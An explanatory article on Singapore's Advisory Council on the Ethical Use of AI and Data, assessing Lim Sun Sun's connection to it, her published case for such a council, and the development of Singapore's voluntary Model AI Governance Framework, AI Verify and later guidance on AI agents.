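# Lim Sun Sun and Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data

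## What the council was and how Lim Sun Sun is connected to it

In 2018 Singapore's government set up an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data to advise on how companies should develop and use artificial intelligence. Its eleven members came from business, law, academia and public service, and V.K. Rajah, a former Attorney-General, chaired it. The council worked with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state agency that promotes the digital economy and regulates telecommunications and media. Lim Sun Sun, a professor in Singapore who writes about technology and society, argued publicly for such a body in July 2018. She is not on the government's list of members, and no record of a later appointment has been found.

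Lim studies communication and technology. Much of her research concerns how families use digital devices in daily life, how technology changes work, and the ethics of AI. She taught at the National University of Singapore from 2003 to 2016, as she recounts in Asia Research News' *Professor Lim Sun Sun*. From 2017 to 2022 she was a professor at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) and headed its humanities, arts and social sciences, according to Coursalytics' *Sun Lim*, a copy of a longer biography. In December 2022 she moved to Singapore Management University (SMU) as Vice President for Partnerships and Engagement and a tenured professor, as Singapore Management University (2022) announced. Between 2018 and 2020 she was also a Nominated Member of Parliament. The president appoints Nominated Members, who do not stand for election, on the recommendation of a Special Select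 Committee, as Ho and Choo explain in *Providing Independent and Non-Partisan Views*.

### Three projects announced together

IMDA planned the council as one part of a set. On 5 June 2018 S. Iswaran, then Minister for Communications and Information, gave the opening speech at an event called Innovfest Unbound, and the agency issued a fact sheet to go with it, IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018). It describes three projects:

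- the council itself;
- a discussion paper from the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which administers Singapore's data protection law;
- a five-year research programme at SMU.

IMDA used "ethics" to refer to fairness, transparency and the ability to explain an AI system's decision. IMDA also had a commercial aim, stated in the fact sheet, of making Singapore a hub for AI development.

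The PDPC's paper gave the council a text to work on. It proposed two principles: decisions that AI makes or assists should be explainable, transparent and fair to consumers, and AI systems should be human-centric. It also outlined four stages in which a company might apply them: identifying its objectives, choosing internal governance measures, managing its relations with consumers, and assessing the risks of its decisions. This draft led to the Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework), which is voluntary guidance for organisations that use AI.

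The research programme was meant to provide the council and the government with scholarship. The National Research Foundation and IMDA funded it with a S$4.5 million grant, and Singapore Management University (SMU) opened a Centre for AI and Data Governance in its law school on 24 September 2018 (SMU, 2018). The centre started with eight projects on subjects including trust in AI, privacy, the labour force, driverless vehicles, financial technology and intellectual property. It has since merged with another SMU centre to form the SMU Centre for Digital Law.

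### What the council could and could not do

The Minister for Communications and Information appointed the council, and IMDA assigned its work. The council was to discuss ethical problems with companies' ethics boards, ask consumer advocates what the public expected of AI and would accept, and persuade private investors to consider ethics before investing in businesses that build or adopt AI. It was also to help IMDA set up two supporting panels, one of legal and technical experts and one of international experts. It would help the government develop ethics standards and publish voluntary guidelines and codes of practice for industry.

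In an ITU News interview, *How Singapore aims to ensure consumer trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Yeong Zee Kin, an assistant chief executive of IMDA, said the council would advise the government on the legal, ethical and policy issues that arise when the private sector uses data-driven technologies, and support it with general guidance to businesses. He argued that people who trust AI-powered products will be willing to use them, so responsible practice helps the industry grow. Neither his description nor the fact sheet mentions a role in examining the government's own use of AI.

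Neither document gives the council power to make binding rules, inspect companies' systems, rule on complaints or impose fines. This was deliberate. Yeong told ITU News that legislation would be premature while the technology and its commercial uses were at an early stage, and that it could stifle innovation. The council's recommendations would instead inform the government about possible approaches, including any need for regulation later. Yeong said sector regulators, such as the Monetary Authority of Singapore (the central bank), could adapt the voluntary framework for their own industries.

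Three terms describe what such a body might do, and they differ in how much a company has to listen:

- **Advice** is a recommendation to someone who makes the decision and is free to reject it.
- **Voluntary guidance** is a standard that organisations may adopt but that carries no legal penalty of its own.
- **Oversight** means examining how organisations use AI, with some ability to have mistakes corrected.

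The Advisory Council gave advice and helped produce voluntary guidance, but its published terms did not extend to oversight. Suppose a bank's software wrongly turns down loan applicants from one part of the city. An adviser can tell IMDA that lenders ought to look for such errors, and a guidance document can explain how, but the bank can ignore the guidance. A body with oversight can examine the software and get the bank to fix it.

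### Members and first meeting

IMDA announced the full membership on 30 August 2018 in *Composition of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The official list is alphabetical after the chairman. The list below groups members by the posts they held at the time.

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Law | V.K. Rajah (chairman), Essex Court Chambers Duxton |
| International technology companies | Jenni Aldrich, Google; Andreas Ebert, Microsoft; Sara Yu Siying, Alibaba |
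| Banking and investment | Piyush Gupta, DBS; Chia Song Hwee, Temasek International; Amit Anand, Jungle Ventures |
| Other companies | Chen Wei, Social Credits; Hamidah Aidillah Mustafa, Parrot Social |
| University and public bodies | Chan Heng Chee, SUTD; Peter Ho, National Supercomputing Centre Steering Committee |

Eight of the eleven members came from companies, some of which were likely readers of any guidance the council helped write. IMDA also said the members included "advocates of social and consumer interests", but the list does not identify them, and nobody is listed under a consumer association. The mix seems reasonable for a body that wanted companies to adopt a code voluntarily, though it would have been awkward for one meant to police them.

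The council first met on Friday 30 November 2018, according to IMDA's *Inaugural Meeting of Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI* (2018). *Inaugural meeting of the Advisory Council*, on IMDA's website, reports that the members discussed the PDPC's paper, made many suggestions for improving the draft framework and asked for wider consultation on it. IMDA did not publish the suggestions or report who made them, so it is hard to tell from this account how far the members disagreed with the draft or with one another.

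### The council after 2018

In February 2020 Murali Pillai, a Member of Parliament, asked in a parliamentary question for an update on the council's work. The Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI, 2020) replied that the council had "made a good start" in helping organisations to improve how they govern AI. It wrote that the council had gathered the views of industry and advised the government on developing and updating the Model Framework. Because its own minister had appointed the council, the ministry's favourable assessment should carry only modest weight.

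A month later another member, Leon Perera, asked whether the government was considering binding regulations for AI systems. MCI (2020) kept to the position Yeong had described in 2018. It answered that it had no immediate plans for new laws because the technology was still young, and it listed the council among the measures already in place.

The latest dated reference to the council is in a ministerial reply of April 2023, which appears in Leader of the Opposition's *Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore* (2023). This is weak evidence that the members were still meeting, and it is unclear whether the council is active in 2026. In February 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced a national council on AI to provide "strategic direction" on the use of the technology, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore to establish national council to set AI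 direction* (2026). That is a separate body with a different task, and its creation does not show what happened to the older one.

### Whether Lim was a member

Lim was not among the eleven council members IMDA announced in August 2018. The member from SUTD, her university at the time, was Chan Heng Chee, who chaired its Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities. IMDA's December 2018 release repeats the list, and the caption to its group photograph names the same eleven.

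Lim did receive a public appointment that autumn, as a Nominated Member of Parliament. The Special Select Committee considered 48 proposals and put forward nine names, including Lim's (Parliament of Singapore, *Nominated Members of Parliament*, 2018). When the nominations were announced on 17 September, less than three weeks after IMDA's list, Channel NewsAsia's *Paralympian Yip Pin Xiu, Sakae Holdings chairman Douglas Foo* (2018) identified her by her post at SUTD and her seat on the Media Literacy Council. The nine began their term on 26 September (Parliament of Singapore, 2019), about two months before the council first met. Lim said she planned to speak in Parliament about changes in the workplace, citizens' readiness for digital life, gender diversity in the technology sector, media literacy and education (SUTD, *Prof Lim Sun Sun nominated as NMP*, 2018). AsiaGlobal Online's *Sun Sun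 Lim* also credits her with advocating more responsible use of AI as a Nominated Member.

Her later biographies list several public bodies, but not the Advisory Council. The notice of her move to SMU in 2022 mentions the Social Science Research Council, the Singapore Environment Council and the Media Literacy Council, along with her part in leading research for an alliance against online harms to women and girls. A biography from her SUTD years, International Institute of Communications' *Sun Sun Lim (Prof)*, lists the same three councils. Her more recent faculty profile, Singapore Management University's *Sun Sun Lim*, adds the SkillsFuture Research Advisory Panel. It also lists the post closest to the council's subject, a seat on the executive committee of the AI Ethics and Governance Special Interest Group of the Singapore Computer Society, where she is a Fellow and a vice president of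 the Women in Tech chapter. That seat is in an association of computing professionals and is not a ministerial appointment to a national council.

These omissions are some evidence that Lim did not sit on the council. A biography of a scholar who names AI ethics as a research interest would likely mention a seat on a national AI ethics council, especially if it mentions an environment council. But the evidence is weaker than the number of biographies suggests, because they share much of their wording and are probably based on the same few texts. Later versions could also have left out a short term on the council.

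The council could be confused with the expert panel of SMU's research centre, which had sixteen members at the launch in 2018. Lim was not one of them. SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Sun Sun Lim*, a profile on the website of the centre's successor, gives the same appointments as her faculty profile, and SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Affiliates* does not list her among the honorary fellows and affiliates. IMDA also planned two panels for the council itself, but their membership is harder to check because the agency's 2018 releases do not name anyone on them.

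This evidence does not support calling Lim a member of the council. A later appointment remains possible, because the council continued for at least a year after the later of IMDA's two published lists, and no list of members from after December 2018 has been found. The record does connect Lim to the council through a newspaper article. On 3 July 2018, four weeks after the government announced its plan and eight weeks before it named the members, Lim and Roland Bouffanais, an engineering professor at SUTD, argued for such a body in the Business Times. They wrote as outside commentators, and SUTD, their university, republished the article as *Keep an eye on AI and Big Data* (2018).

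## Lim's argument for a council on AI and data ethics

In their article, Lim and Bouffanais welcomed the government's plan for the Advisory Council and argued that a country digitising as quickly as Singapore needed such a body. They wrote that when AI breaks ethical norms, the harm is usually less obvious than driverless cars maiming people or factory robots running wild, and is increasingly widespread.

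Lim had made part of this case a few months earlier in the Straits Times, during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. In *Why ethical guard rails are vital*, she objected that a handful of technology companies controlled data on so many people. She wanted ethical principles written into industry codes and into a regulatory framework with "greater scrutiny and oversight". Her later article with Bouffanais linked this general demand to a specific institution.

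Their case, in the text that SUTD republished, consists of three arguments:

| Subject | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Deep learning is hard to grasp even at a basic level. Ethics guidelines centre on privacy, and policy makers lack the capacity to assess the technology. | A council of experts from universities and industry should assess whether new technologies and their uses are ethical. |
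| Hidden errors | Deep-learning systems programme themselves. Developers cannot fully follow how the systems process data, so they may not be able to tell an error from a valid but unexpected answer. | Errors may go uncorrected and do wide harm, so the state needs a body that watches for them. |
| Biased data | Organisations use algorithms to decide on jobs, college places and insurance rates. Distorted data makes those algorithms unfair, no signal shows that they need correcting, and the people affected have almost no recourse. | The state needs a body that can respond to unfair decisions which individuals cannot detect or contest. |

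Lim and Bouffanais stated their conclusion about complexity explicitly. Their case is weakest on hidden errors and biased data, where they described the problem but left the reader to infer that a council would help.

### Whether complexity calls for a council

Deep learning is a method in which a computer adjusts the millions or billions of numbers in a network until the network's answers fit a set of examples. Lim and Bouffanais were right that most people, including most policy makers, would struggle to follow a researcher's account of it. But a person can often judge what a system does without understanding how it works. Drug regulators have approved medicines based on trials before anyone fully knew how the medicines worked, and an examiner can test an AI system on cases with known answers and count the mistakes. So the difficulty of the technology seems at least as good a reason for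 testing and audit as for a council. Singapore later built AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, for this purpose and made it open-source in 2023, according to MCI.

Policy makers' lack of expertise is a problem, but a government can also solve it by hiring specialists into a regulator. They could work on the subject every day and, if the law allowed, demand access to companies' systems. A council costs less and takes less time to set up. Its members also have careers elsewhere, which may make it easier for them to tell a ministry something unwelcome.

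A better argument for a council than the article's is that a test needs a standard, and engineers cannot settle the standard by themselves. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of two groups, with 40 qualified applicants in the first and 20 in the second. A perfectly accurate program would shortlist 40 and 20. If the employer insists on equal numbers and shortlists 30 from each, it turns away ten qualified applicants from the first group and shortlists ten unqualified ones from the second. Some would call the unequal shortlist fair because it contains no mistakes. Others would reply that the second group had worse schooling, and that an accurate program passes the disadvantage on. An audit can measure the mistakes and the gap between the groups, but it cannot determine which matters more. A council with members from different walks of life could reasonably advise on that.

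### Whether deep learning programmes itself

The claim that deep learning "programmes itself" is about half right. The training process, rather than a person, produces the rule that links a CV to a score. But people choose the training examples, the objective, the design of the network and the passing score. An employer that trains a program on its own past hiring decisions has chosen to treat those decisions as correct. If its managers preferred graduates of one university, the program will probably learn the same preference, and an auditor can trace it to a human choice and question that choice.

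People make the choices that shape an AI system, so a government can require them to record and defend those choices. If a system designed itself, it would be hard to say who should answer for its errors.

Lim and Bouffanais also asked how developers could tell an error from a legitimate surprise when they cannot follow the system's reasoning. Researchers can now trace some of the steps inside a large network, but their explanations are still partial. People can often find errors without such an explanation because the correct answer eventually becomes known, as when a biopsy shows whether a program read a scan correctly. In hiring, however, a company learns how well the people it hired perform but never learns how the people it rejected would have done. Hidden errors are therefore most worrying where a decision prevents anyone from observing what would have happened otherwise.

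The argument from hidden errors also fits poorly with the argument from complexity. Lim and Bouffanais wanted experts to assess AI because lay people cannot understand it, yet they held that the people who build a system cannot fully understand it either. A council that meets from time to time would surely understand it less. Their position is consistent if the experts' job is to judge a system's purposes, data and test results rather than explain its inner workings, which is probably the most sensible reading of the article.

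### What a council could do for a rejected applicant

Of the three arguments, the one about biased data is closest to the experience of a person harmed by AI. For example, a woman might apply for a job after four years at home with her children. The employer's program gives her a low score because it was trained on the company's past hiring, and the company rarely hired people with career gaps. She receives a standard rejection without knowing that a program ranked her, and the employer sees nothing wrong.

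Lim and Bouffanais complained that big data lacks a feedback loop to show when an algorithm needs refining, which describes this situation well. But anyone with the full records who looked for the problem could find it in minutes. Suppose the company had 1,000 applicants, and the program shortlisted 160 of the 800 without a career break (20%) and 10 of the 200 with one (5%). An auditor who saw that gap could remove the break from the 190 rejected applications that show one and run them again. If 30 of them now passed, the break alone had kept those 30 people off the shortlist. The applicant cannot do any of this because she has only her own rejection letter.

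The premise that people have almost no recourse is more about a gap in the law than about the technology. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect less than six weeks before the article appeared, gives people in many cases a right to have a human review a fully automated decision. Recourse in Singapore was narrower. Asked about people affected by data breaches, Iswaran (2019) said in *Response by Minister S Iswaran at the Committee of Supply Debate* that they could seek compensation from the organisation, sue it or go to mediation. These options would do little for the woman if the employer kept her data safe but judged her badly.

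The Ministry of Manpower later addressed hiring software. Its *Guidelines for Employers’ Use of Automated Decision-Making Tools* (2024) records an exchange with the Leader of the Opposition in which the government's speaker said that officials dealt quickly with every complaint and that a database of complaint types would help them protect employees. Such a database could supply some of the feedback that Lim and Bouffanais found lacking, but it would miss applicants who do not suspect the software and so have no reason to complain about it.

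The Advisory Council had no powers over companies, so it could not have helped this woman directly. It could have advised IMDA that employers should compare shortlisting rates between groups and offer a human review on request. That might have helped the next applicant, if the employer followed the advice.

### Oversight from an advisory body

Lim and Bouffanais wrote that states must "move beyond mere guidelines" and set up advisory bodies able to provide "essential oversight". These two roles are hard to reconcile, because a body that only advises cannot make a company correct a mistake. Perhaps they meant oversight in a looser sense, such as keeping watch and warning the government. One of the precedents they cited, Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was an advisory body.

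Lim and Bouffanais had asked for specialists from academia and industry, and the council that the government appointed eight weeks later only partly matched this. Most members came from industry, and the only one with a university post chaired a centre on cities. Asia Society describes the members as representatives of government and the private sector, without mentioning academics. Some of the company members may have had the technical knowledge that Lim and Bouffanais wanted, and the planned expert panel could have supplied more. But the article had also warned that powerful corporations held much of the world's data "beyond the control of any state", and Google, Microsoft and Alibaba each had a member on the council. These members knew how large AI systems work in practice, but their companies had an interest in keeping any rules light.

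The council also disappointed the hope for something beyond guidelines, because it helped to write guidelines. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) describes the first edition of the Model Framework as a voluntary, ready-to-use tool that the PDPC and IMDA proposed with the council's advice.

A defender of the council can answer that advice works before harm occurs. Good guidance can change how hundreds of employers set up their software before anyone applies, while a complaint or a lawsuit comes after an applicant has been rejected and usually concerns one person. The government also released the framework quickly, on 23 January 2019, less than eight weeks after the council's first meeting. A binding law would almost certainly have taken longer. Officials meant to keep revising the framework, and Sidhu and Azmi (2019), in *Singapore’s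 AI governance framework aimed at human-centric solutions*, reported that the council would advise IMDA on a "living document".

This reply shows that an advisory council can be worth having, but not that it can replace a body with powers. Careful employers are the most likely to adopt voluntary guidance, while the applicant in the example most needs protection from a careless one. It is also unclear whether businesses would have resisted firmer rules. Sidhu and Azmi cited a figure of 56% of executives in Asia who thought that governments should regulate AI, although support for regulation in general is weak evidence of support for any particular law.

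Later exchanges in Parliament suggest that the disagreement has continued. Louis Chua, an opposition member, asked the government to consider an "Algorithm Committee" to look into how e-commerce, ride-hailing and delivery platforms allocate business, so that suppliers and consumers could trust them to be fair. Deputy Prime Minister Gan, in *Oral reply to PQ on proposal for formation of algorithm committee*, pointed to existing measures to promote responsible use and protect people from discriminatory outcomes. In 2026 the communications ministry, now called MDDI, still described its transparency guidelines for chatbots as a voluntary baseline. It added that the government would consider how organisations deploy the technology, what harms may arise and how well existing measures work.

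### What Lim raised in Parliament

As a Nominated Member of Parliament, Lim could raise the subject with ministers directly, and she did so in the 2019 budget debate. In that debate, members propose cutting a ministry's budget by a token $100 so that they can speak about its policies. Parliament of Singapore's *Order Paper Supplement* (2019), dated 28 February, lists a cut in Lim's name under the communications ministry, titled "Proposed Model AI Governance Framework". The government had released the framework for consultation five weeks earlier. Another member, Vikram Nair, filed a cut on the ethical use of AI.

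Iswaran told the House on 4 March 2019 that Lim would "be happy to note" that the government had enlisted the council, along with regulators and business associations, to encourage companies to adopt the framework. The order paper gives only the title of her topic, but his wording suggests that she had asked how the government would get companies to use it. If so, her question addressed the main weakness of voluntary guidance. Iswaran described efforts to promote the framework but did not offer a duty to comply or any new power for the council. He also spoke of the council as a partner in spreading the framework, a role quite different from that of the watchful body Lim and Bouffanais had described eight months earlier.

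In the following year's debate, other members raised the topics closest to the article. The Parliament of Singapore's *Order Paper Supplement* (2020) lists Lim's cut under the communications ministry as "Communication in a Digitalised World". Ong Teng Koon filed the cut on ethical issues in the use of data, and Yee Chia Hsing filed one on regulating facial recognition.

Lim did speak about data sharing that year. In *COS Debate 2020 (Speech by SMS Janil Puthucheary)*, Puthucheary (2020) credited her on 28 February with the point that the government would share more data with companies and researchers in future. He was describing a new system that had cut the time public agencies needed to share a first set of core data from several months to four weeks. Access to government data is a different matter from telling citizens who holds data about them, but her point fits the complaint in her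 2018 column that too few organisations controlled too much data, since wider access would let researchers and smaller companies use some of it.

Biographies of Lim describe her parliamentary work more broadly. AsiaGlobal Online credits her with advocating "transparency in data sharing" and responsible use of AI, and the SMU Centre for Digital Law mentions the governance of big data. These are short summaries, probably written by Lim or from material she supplied, and they do not quote or date any speech. The ministers' replies are better evidence that she raised AI governance and data sharing, though they contain little detail about what she proposed.

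Lim and Bouffanais's 2018 article cited Singapore's planned network of smart lamp posts, which would record the weather, track people and traffic, and recognise faces. In February 2020 Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition Workers' Party, asked in Parliament about trials of these lamp posts. In *COS Debate 2020 (Speech by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)*, Balakrishnan (2020) replied that only officers with a legitimate use could see the data. He said that analysts would work with records stripped of identities, that the police could identify faces when looking for missing persons or investigating, and that the law made it a crime for public officers to mishandle data. The government applies these controls to itself. The Advisory Council's published terms dealt with the private sector, so the lamp posts, one of Lim and Bouffanais's most concrete reasons for wanting a council, apparently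 fell outside its work.

While she was in Parliament, Lim was willing to consider legislation on at least one related subject, children's digital rights. In *Protecting the digital rights of the young in Internet-saturated Singapore*, she suggested that the country might need to amend its Children and Young Persons Act, which did not explicitly provide for those rights.

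## The Model AI Governance Framework and the council's part in it

The PDPC took less than eight months to turn its discussion paper of June 2018 into a published guide, the Model Framework, and the council joined the work late. In July, the PDPC's commissioner told a privacy conference that his agency would work with the council to turn the paper into a model framework (Tan, 2018, *Keynote Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Commissioner of PDPC*). At the council's first meeting, in November, the members asked for wider consultation, and the official statement said an updated draft would follow soon (Scoop, 2018, *Inaugural Meeting of Singapore's Council on AI and Data*). The PDPC released the first edition for public consultation in January 2019.

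### How much the council changed

IMDA did not publish the members' suggestions, so the best way to judge their influence is to compare the texts from before and after the meeting. Most of the framework was already in the PDPC's *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018), which contains both principles, three ways of dividing a decision between a person and a machine, and a matrix for choosing among them by the probability and severity of harm. The PDPC adapted the three approaches from a 2014 article by the American legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale. When the discussion paper came out, the government had named the council's chairman but none of its other members, so the council almost certainly did not originate these ideas.

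The PDPC did revise its advice, in the first edition, the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), and again in the second, the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). Some of the changes affect how much the text asks of a company:

| Subject | Paper, June 2018 | First edition, January 2019 | Second edition, January 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people about AI | Companies should consider it | Companies should do it | The PDPC encourages companies to do it |
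| Human review of a fully automated decision | It could be reasonable to offer one | It is reasonable if the effect on the individual is material | It would be reasonable if the effect on a consumer may be material |
| Letting people opt out | Companies should consider offering it | Companies should weigh six factors before deciding | Companies may wish to weigh six factors before deciding |
| Safety-critical systems | Design them to avoid bodily harm | Companies should ensure that a person can take control | It would be prudent to ensure that a person can take control |

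The advice on disclosure became firmer after the council met, then softer a year later. The PDPC credits the council with advice on both editions, but nothing published shows whether the members asked for either change. Officials could have made the changes on their own, or in response to the 19 organisations that the PDPC thanks for feedback on the first edition. DBS, Microsoft and Temasek are among the 19 and each also had someone on the council, so even a change traced to one of these companies might not have come through the council.

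The request for wider consultation is the only known case of the PDPC doing something the council had asked for. The PDPC may have planned a consultation anyway, since its June paper had already invited companies and trade associations to discuss and adapt the draft. The council's documented influence is therefore small. Its actual influence may have been larger, but probably as a sounding board rather than a drafter, since Tan expected it to be an "effective barometer of business needs and ground sentiments".

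### The two principles and four areas of guidance

The first principle is that AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair. To meet it, a company should be able to explain how its system reaches a prediction, tell people about its use of AI and avoid unintended discrimination. The PDPC concedes that nobody can do this perfectly and asks companies to strive for it. It does not choose a measure of fairness, which is important in the hiring case below.

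The PDPC's second principle is that AI should be human-centric, meaning that companies should treat people's interests, including their well-being and safety, as the primary considerations when they design, develop and deploy a system.

The PDPC then gives guidance in four areas:

- **Internal governance.** A company assigns responsibility for its AI to particular staff, trains them and makes sure that managers hear about problems. Mastercard, one of the PDPC's examples, has a council of senior staff who must approve high-risk uses.
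- **Human involvement.** The company decides how far a person should control each kind of decision.
- **Operations management.** Staff record where data came from, look for bias in it, test the system and keep a trail of its decisions. If they cannot explain a system, they can at least document that it gives the same answer in the same situation. The PDPC warns that this is no equivalent to an explanation, and rightly, because a biased program can be perfectly consistent.
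- **Communication.** The company tells people that it uses AI, explains decisions where appropriate and gives them a way to comment or ask for a review.

### Choosing how much a person decides

The PDPC describes three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who controls the decision | The PDPC's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | AI recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts | A doctor uses AI to identify possible diagnoses, then makes the final one |
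| Human over the loop | AI operates while a person supervises and can take over or adjust it | A driver changes a navigation system's route during the trip |
| Human out of the loop | AI decides, and nobody can override it | An online shop recommends products automatically |

To choose among them, a company first states what it wants from AI, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and weighs that against the risks. It then rates both the likelihood and the severity of harm to people as high or low, which gives a matrix with four boxes. The company should also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether a person could usefully step in. In high-speed finance, for example, nobody can approve each trade. Finally, the company records its reasoning and reviews the choice from time to time.

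The matrix guides judgement but does not settle the answer. In the 2018 paper, the PDPC suggested keeping a human in the loop where the probability and severity of harm are both high, and its worked example in the later editions leaves humans out of the loop for low-severity decisions. The matrix does not specify a level of human involvement for harm that is severe but unlikely. The company also assesses the risk itself, even though a low rating saves it money.

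In the PDPC's worked example, an online shop wants to recommend food automatically, based on customers' browsing and past purchases. The PDPC defines the harm as recommending something the customer does not need. The customer can ignore the suggestion, so the harm is minor and no person needs to be involved.

The answer depends on how the company defines harm. In the first edition, the PDPC added that if the system kept promoting sugary drinks to certain people, the shop should consider adjusting it because of concern about diabetes. The PDPC dropped this example from the second edition and kept only a general reminder to review the choice. The omission is a pity, because the example shows a limit of the method. A better recommender makes fewer irrelevant suggestions, which reduces the harm the PDPC defined, but it may also sell more sugary drinks to someone who should avoid them. It would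 still make little sense for an employee to approve each recommendation, but the shop could change what the system promotes.

In hiring, the severity of harm is high because a wrong rejection can cost someone a job, which is hard to put right once another person has filled the post. The probability of harm depends on the program, but an employer that has not tested it has no good reason to assume the probability is low. The method therefore suggests keeping a human in the loop.

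In practice this can mean very little. In the earlier example, a program shortlisted 170 of 1,000 applicants and rejected 830. A recruiter who spent three minutes on each rejected application would need more than 40 hours, and the employer probably bought the program to save that time. If the recruiter reads the 170 and approves the 830 rejections with one click, a person has technically acted on every decision. In the first edition, the PDPC made this worse by reasoning that a decision needs no second review if a person reviewed it before confirming it. The second edition omits that statement but still recommends human review only for fully automated decisions, so the recruiter's click could deprive the applicant of the review that would have helped her.

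Testing across groups would protect her better. The second edition describes pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants with games and AI. The company checks its models against the four-fifths rule from American employment practice, which requires the selection rate for a protected group to be at least 80% of the majority's. If a model selects 50 of 100 men, it must select at least 40 of 100 women. The program in the earlier example would fail this test. It shortlisted 20% of applicants without a career break, so it needed to shortlist at least 16% of the 200 applicants with one, or 32 people, but it shortlisted 10.

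The PDPC's illustration assumes that all 200 men and women are qualified, so it avoids the hardest question, which is what fairness requires when one group has more qualified applicants. In the earlier example, where one group has twice as many qualified applicants as the other, a program that makes no mistakes fails the four-fifths rule. An employer that adopts the rule has taken a position on what fairness requires, and the framework contains no guidance on whether that position is right.

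The framework also has a gap in coverage, because the PDPC does not intend it for organisations that merely install an update that adds AI to off-the-shelf software. A small employer whose recruitment software gains a ranking feature may fall into this group, and is less likely than a large company to have anyone who could test the feature.

### From guidance to testing

After 2020 the government worked more on tools that check whether a system behaves as its owner claims. In May 2022 it launched AI Verify for companies that want to demonstrate responsible AI "in an objective and verifiable manner", according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022). The framework covers eleven principles, and the software runs technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. In June 2023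 IMDA set up a not-for-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, to develop the toolkit with outside contributors, according to NUS Law's *Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes*.

The AI Verify Foundation released the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* on 30 May 2024. It covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It has nine dimensions and includes suggestions for policymakers and model developers, whereas the earlier framework mainly addressed companies that use AI.

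On 22 January 2026 the government launched a framework for AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as building on the 2020 framework. IMDA's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced a revision on 20 May. The new material covers systems of several agents, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, is one reason the recruiter in the hiring example might approve 830 rejections without reading them.

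On 14 October 2026, IMDA announced a guide to testing AI agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *No single safeguard is sufficient*). Under the guide, companies examine the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). The accreditation scheme covers testers of systems in fields including health care, finance and hiring, according to a report from when the government first described it (Roy Choudhury, 2026, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*). The scheme should make competent testers easier to find, but it does not require careless employers to hire them.

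### Lim and Chng on AI Verify

Lim Sun Sun assessed the testing approach with Gerry Chng, who worked in cyber risk advice at Deloitte. In *Verifying AI* (Lim and Chng, 2024), they considered whether Singapore's experiment in AI governance would set the benchmark for others. They wrote that the foundation's work "could serve as a blueprint for future governance frameworks", provided that many more organisations adopt the toolkit and contribute to it.

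They saw AI Verify's main advantage as being usable by people who are not data scientists. Free software for measuring bias already existed, but it was made for data scientists and a company's risk managers struggled to use it, so the developers of a model were often left to check their own work. AI Verify puts the tests into one application and produces reports that managers can read. A company can also run it on its own computers, so it does not have to send confidential data or its model to an outside auditor.

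Their reservations are mostly practical:

- The version they examined, 0.10, had seven algorithmic tests and could not assess generative AI. One early user had difficulty testing a chatbot for human resources.
- The project had only 14 active contributors on GitHub, the site that hosts its code.
- The foundation's publicity did not speak clearly to its different audiences, and its three accounts of companies using the toolkit gave little detail.
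- Experts had no agreed baseline for what counts as a good enough score on fairness or explainability in a particular use.

The foundation has since worked on the first of these problems. A testing programme that began in February 2025 had covered 30 applications, including generative AI and agents, in 14 sectors by the time Roy Choudhury reported on it. The missing baselines are harder to supply because they require choices like the one in the hiring example, which more code will not settle.

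Lim and Chng judged the toolkit largely by whether companies would adopt it. They did not discuss what should happen when a company refuses to test, or tests and ignores a bad result. The emphasis differs noticeably from Lim's 2018 article with Bouffanais, in which they wanted states to go further than guidelines. Lim and Chng held that governance cannot depend on legislation alone, but this is compatible with having some legislation. They also thought that a partnership between government and technology companies might serve both the public interest and commercial aims. Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the foundation's leading members, so the partnership has the same mix of expertise and commercial interest as the council.

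### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

Officials called legislation premature in 2018 and have since defended voluntary guidance as a way to learn before legislating. Teo argued in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* (2024) that developing and validating safeguards first would give "a much stronger basis for new laws and regulations". Yeong wrote in *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation* (2024) that the country was ready to introduce new laws if necessary.

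This is a good argument for waiting, but it weakens the longer the wait lasts. AI will still be changing in ten years, so change alone cannot justify postponing rules indefinitely. In hiring, the possible harm is well understood, and a basic test for it takes a few lines of arithmetic. Harjani (2025), in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, doubted more generally whether existing laws and voluntary guidelines were sufficient for the risks of some applications. He was particularly concerned about people who deliberately attack or manipulate AI systems, since guidance for well-meaning companies does little to deter them.

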